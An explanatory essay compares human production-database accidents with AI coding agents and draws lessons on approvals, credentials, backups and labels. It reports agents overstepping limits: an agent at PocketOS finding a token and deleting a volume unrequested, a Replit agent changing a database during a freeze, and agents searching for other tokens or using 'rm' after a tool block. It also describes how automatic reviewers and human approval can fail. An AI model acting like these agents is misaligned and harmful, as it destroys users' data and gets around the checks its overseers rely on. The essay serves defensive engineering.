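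A program can also block a command when the user hasn't named its target. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest matching name. The automatic reviewer is meant to block such a command because the job might belong to someone else.

### Passing the question to a person

If an agent can't confirm its own commands, a person can do it instead, but people who review many similar requests start approving them out of habit. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, up from its earlier figure of 93%. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

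In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. But a command run in the wrong environment would probably be harder to catch, because the command itself looks correct.

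People reviewing agents' code in real projects show a similar trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who reviewed such code repeatedly. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. The typical change stayed the same size, though size is only a rough measure of difficulty. But some reviewers may have learned which changes were safe.

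Approving a command can be harder than reviewing code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that an action's effects may never appear in the code the agent produces. It also cites data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Watching and interrupting may suit a long task better than approving each step, but it can't stop a deletion that takes a single request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found no earlier study of how developers decide whether to approve individual requests.

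Asking users fewer, larger questions may help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. Many of those plans may be rejected over design, so the figure doesn't show that users are catching dangers. Still, one long list of planned changes alerted Grigorev.

#### An automatic reviewer

To counter approval fatigue, Anthropic has a model review the commands. In the experiment with paid testers, the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic had already flagged for review, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer and 6.3% of those with manual approval. This wasn't a controlled comparison, and people may use the two modes for different kinds of work.

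In an earlier test, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. The reviewer blocked only 0.4% of ordinary commands, which matters because frequent false alarms lead people to turn a safeguard off.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but generally not their output. This keeps hostile text in a file or web page from influencing the reviewer, but it can also miss a wrong-environment error if only the output shows that a session is connected to production. Similarly, the reviewer can't tell whether an agent looked up a job's number or made it up, which Anthropic acknowledges. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

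### Credentials an agent can find

Separate credentials work on agents for the same reason they work on people: the server rejects an unauthorized request whatever the sender noticed or believed. But, as the PocketOS case showed, an agent's access includes every credential it can read. An engineer might leave a powerful token in a file for years and never think of using it for another task, but an agent can search all the files in seconds. In one incident Anthropic recorded, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens.

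*SNARE* (2026), a study of agents' unauthorised actions, tested four combinations of agent program and model on a harmless data migration, and all four leaked production credentials. They could have completed the migration by referring to the credentials through environment variables. A leak puts a working credential in one more place where an agent or a person can find it, even though the leak itself deletes nothing.

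*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who let agents run commands without approval on machines that also held credentials for production databases. Two of the agents deleted tables in production. The tables were temporary ones that the developers had just created, so the deletions did no harm, but none of the controls could have distinguished them from tables that mattered. This single anonymous case can't show how common the situation is, but it is useful because published postmortems almost never cover such harmless events.

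Teams can look for such credentials before they start an agent, as easily as they could after an accident. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes investigators who found that only the parts of a database managed with Prisma were empty, which pointed to a Prisma command. That command needed a database address to do any damage, so they searched the entire project and every local working copy of it for one.

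Keeping the credential out of files is safer still. Abdelwahab describes a connection to Railway in which users log in through a browser and choose which projects the agent can reach. The tokens expire quickly and aren't stored on the user's machine. Madden writes that Prisma plans to run migrations on its own servers, so neither the developer nor the agent needs an address that allows changes to production. An agent could still request a harmful migration, but Prisma would take a backup first.

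Forbidding particular commands is a much weaker protection. GitLab decided against it for its engineers, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives further reasons not to rely on it with agents. The paper covers 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including demonstrated attacks and known weaknesses. In 77 of the reports, rules that restricted an agent's built-in tools didn't apply to commands it ran in a terminal. Some agents used "rm" after a rule had blocked their built-in way of deleting files. A rule against "rm" wouldn't block the many other commands and programming languages that can delete a file.

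### Recovery when the agent doesn't notice

Backups work equally well whether a person or an agent deleted the data, but they matter more with agents, which can do a lot of damage before anyone intervenes. Zhong and colleagues found that the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known. Users couldn't fully recover their data in 40% of the cases where the outcome was known. People are more likely to report serious losses, so both figures may be too high for agents in general.

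At DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the deletion also removed the backups that the owners relied on. A credential that can delete the data should not be able to delete the backups. GitLab's lesson about testing backups applies equally to AI agents.

Agents can sometimes repair their own damage if they see it. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that shows an agent what each command changed and keeps the original files until the user accepts the changes. In 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, but the user could still reject them.

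This result qualifies Abdelwahab's remark that agents tend to carry on after a mistake. Some may do so because nothing shows them what they have done. But the file system protects only files on the user's machine, so it couldn't have undone the PocketOS agent's request to Railway. For remote systems, the hosting company has to provide the delay, as Railway now does.

### What staff know without being told

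GOV.UK's engineers know that content editors use the integration environment to preview real changes, even though its official purpose is testing. Staff learn this from colleagues, complaints and earlier accidents. An agent starts with its instructions, the files it can read and any notes its program loads. If none of these mention the editors, the agent has good reason to treat the environment as disposable. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that real operators' knowledge of their organisation could help them identify a target, and that the researchers' own test left this knowledge out.

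Written limits can replace some of this knowledge. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless jobs in two versions that differed only in whether they stated what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code went beyond its task in 17.1% of runs without the statement and in none with it. Qu and colleagues mainly warn other researchers that such statements make a test too easy, but the result also suggests that it is worth writing down the limits when using an agent.

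In one test, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder. An old settings file among the rubbish held the only copy of some production credentials, and three of the four agent programs tested deleted it. A note about the file might have saved it, but somebody would have had to realise that the file mattered, and staff often don't know that a fact is unusual until a newcomer breaks something.

For this reason, a warning attached to the resource itself is probably more useful than a long document about the whole company. If the label on a test server says that customers use it and that wiping it will erase their work, every agent that looks up the server can read the warning. Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that a warning should state the consequence, though some models ignored even warnings that did.

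#### Memory and long sessions

An engineer who nearly wiped production last month will probably remember it, but an AI agent has no memory of a past session unless its program stores a note and loads it again. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an agent that saves what it learns about a project for later sessions. But the helper agents it starts for parts of a job begin without the earlier conversation, so they may lack a warning the main agent has read.

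Agents don't get tired, which should help with late-evening work like Peterse's on GitLab's replica. But they can follow their first instructions less reliably as a session gets longer. OpenDev deals with this by repeating the relevant instruction when the agent has to make a decision. In 28 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, an instruction disappeared when the program shortened a long conversation, and in 38 the agent had an instruction but ignored it. A better model might help with the second problem but not the first, because the model no longer has the instruction.

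### The same flaw in every copy

A model's bad habit can affect more systems than one engineer's because it can appear wherever people use the model. Different models can also share a habit. *SNARE* found that about one in five harmless tasks led to unauthorised actions across its combinations of programs and models, and in some of Wang and colleagues' rebuilds, every model tested failed.

A second agent is a doubtful substitute for a second person because two agents running on the same model may overlook the same fact. Anthropic reduces this risk by hiding the agent's explanations from its automatic reviewer, so the agent can't persuade the reviewer that a command is safe, but the two could still make the same mistake independently.

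A shared habit can also be easier to correct, because an organisation can change the program that runs all its agents. Qu and colleagues found that one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, went beyond its task in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the program running it. Rates were lowest in OpenHands, which asks before continuing but therefore needs somebody to answer.

A team that has kept the files and the conversation from an incident can also rerun it with an agent many times, and repeat the test on each new version. It can't do the same with an engineer, because nobody can recreate the expectations the engineer had at the time. Abdelwahab says that Railway continuously tests its own agent on real cases.

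Those tests did not prevent the PocketOS deletion. Crane quotes Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as replying that the deletion shouldn't have been possible and that "We have evals for this" (evals are tests of how AI systems behave). Abdelwahab's description suggests that the tests didn't help because they cover the agent Railway built, while PocketOS used a different agent, which sent its request straight to an older interface. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the broader point that good benchmark results don't establish how often incidents happen in production.

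### Are the agent cases new?

Some people see these accidents as ordinary failures to control access, as Amazon did after its December 2025 outage. Madden blames the tools and argues that agents just run into the dangers faster. The Daily WTF, a site that collects stories of bad software, criticised PocketOS for storing the token in its code and Railway for issuing tokens with unlimited permissions.

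A lot of evidence supports this view. GitHub and DigitalOcean lost databases to automated tests that could not choose a command. A junior engineer with Grigorev's state file, or with an unlabelled field for the shadow database's address, could have made the same mistake as the agent. In both cases, tighter permissions or deletion protection would have stopped either a person or an agent.

Gizmodo accepted Amazon's point that a person could have made the same error, but replied that an agent had made it. One outage can't show whether agents create a new problem, because people have caused many similar outages. The stronger argument that they do is how they act when something blocks them. When the agent at PocketOS ran into a credential problem, it found a token and used it to make a deletion that nobody had requested. Some junior engineers might do that, but most would probably ask for help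 first.

Anthropic distinguishes "overeager" actions from "honest mistakes". An agent is overeager when it understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by using a credential it happened to find. It makes an honest mistake when it misunderstands how much an action will affect, for instance because it thinks a shared resource is only for testing. Most wrong-environment errors, which engineers have made for years, are honest mistakes.

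People also work around safeguards, as the programmers who switched off the Rails check did. But engineers usually know they could be fired for breaking a rule, and finding a way around it takes them time. Both deterrents are weaker for an agent. Nobody has compared how often engineers and agents look for another route when given the same blocked task, so the size of the difference is unknown.

The two views explain different parts of these accidents. Poor access control explains why a single command could destroy production in every case, but not why the PocketOS agent decided to delete a volume or why the Replit agent changed a database during a freeze. On either view, better permissions are the right first step, since they limit both honest mistakes and deliberate workarounds. But an organisation that expects workarounds also needs to remove credentials from files and treat a series of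 refused requests as a warning, whereas it might have assumed that a trusted engineer would stop after a refusal.

### The lessons compared

| Lesson from the human cases | Does the reason hold for agents? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Give production a different colour | No, agents receive text and may never receive the prompt | Fails |
| Label systems clearly | Partly, because an agent may read a label without drawing the consequence | Carries over with changes: state the target and the consequence just before the command runs |
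| Make whoever runs the command type the target's name | No, an agent can copy the name or look it up | Fails unless a person has to answer |
| Require an explicit target, with no default | Yes, if the name comes from the user | Carries over |
| Have a person approve risky commands | Partly, because frequent requests lead to habitual approval | Carries over with changes: ask rarely, and show what the command will delete and where |
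| Separate test and production credentials | Yes, a server refuses a person and an agent alike | Carries over, but every credential the agent can read counts as access |
| Forbid particular commands | Hardly, because agents can find other commands with the same effect | Fails as the main protection |
| Keep tested backups and delay deletion | Yes, and agents may destroy more before anyone notices | Carries over, with backups that the agent can't delete |
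| Rely on what experienced staff know | No, agents have only what they can read | Fails unless someone writes it down |
| Learn from earlier accidents | Partly, because agents don't remember them unaided | Carries over with changes: store warnings, and rerun incidents on each new version |
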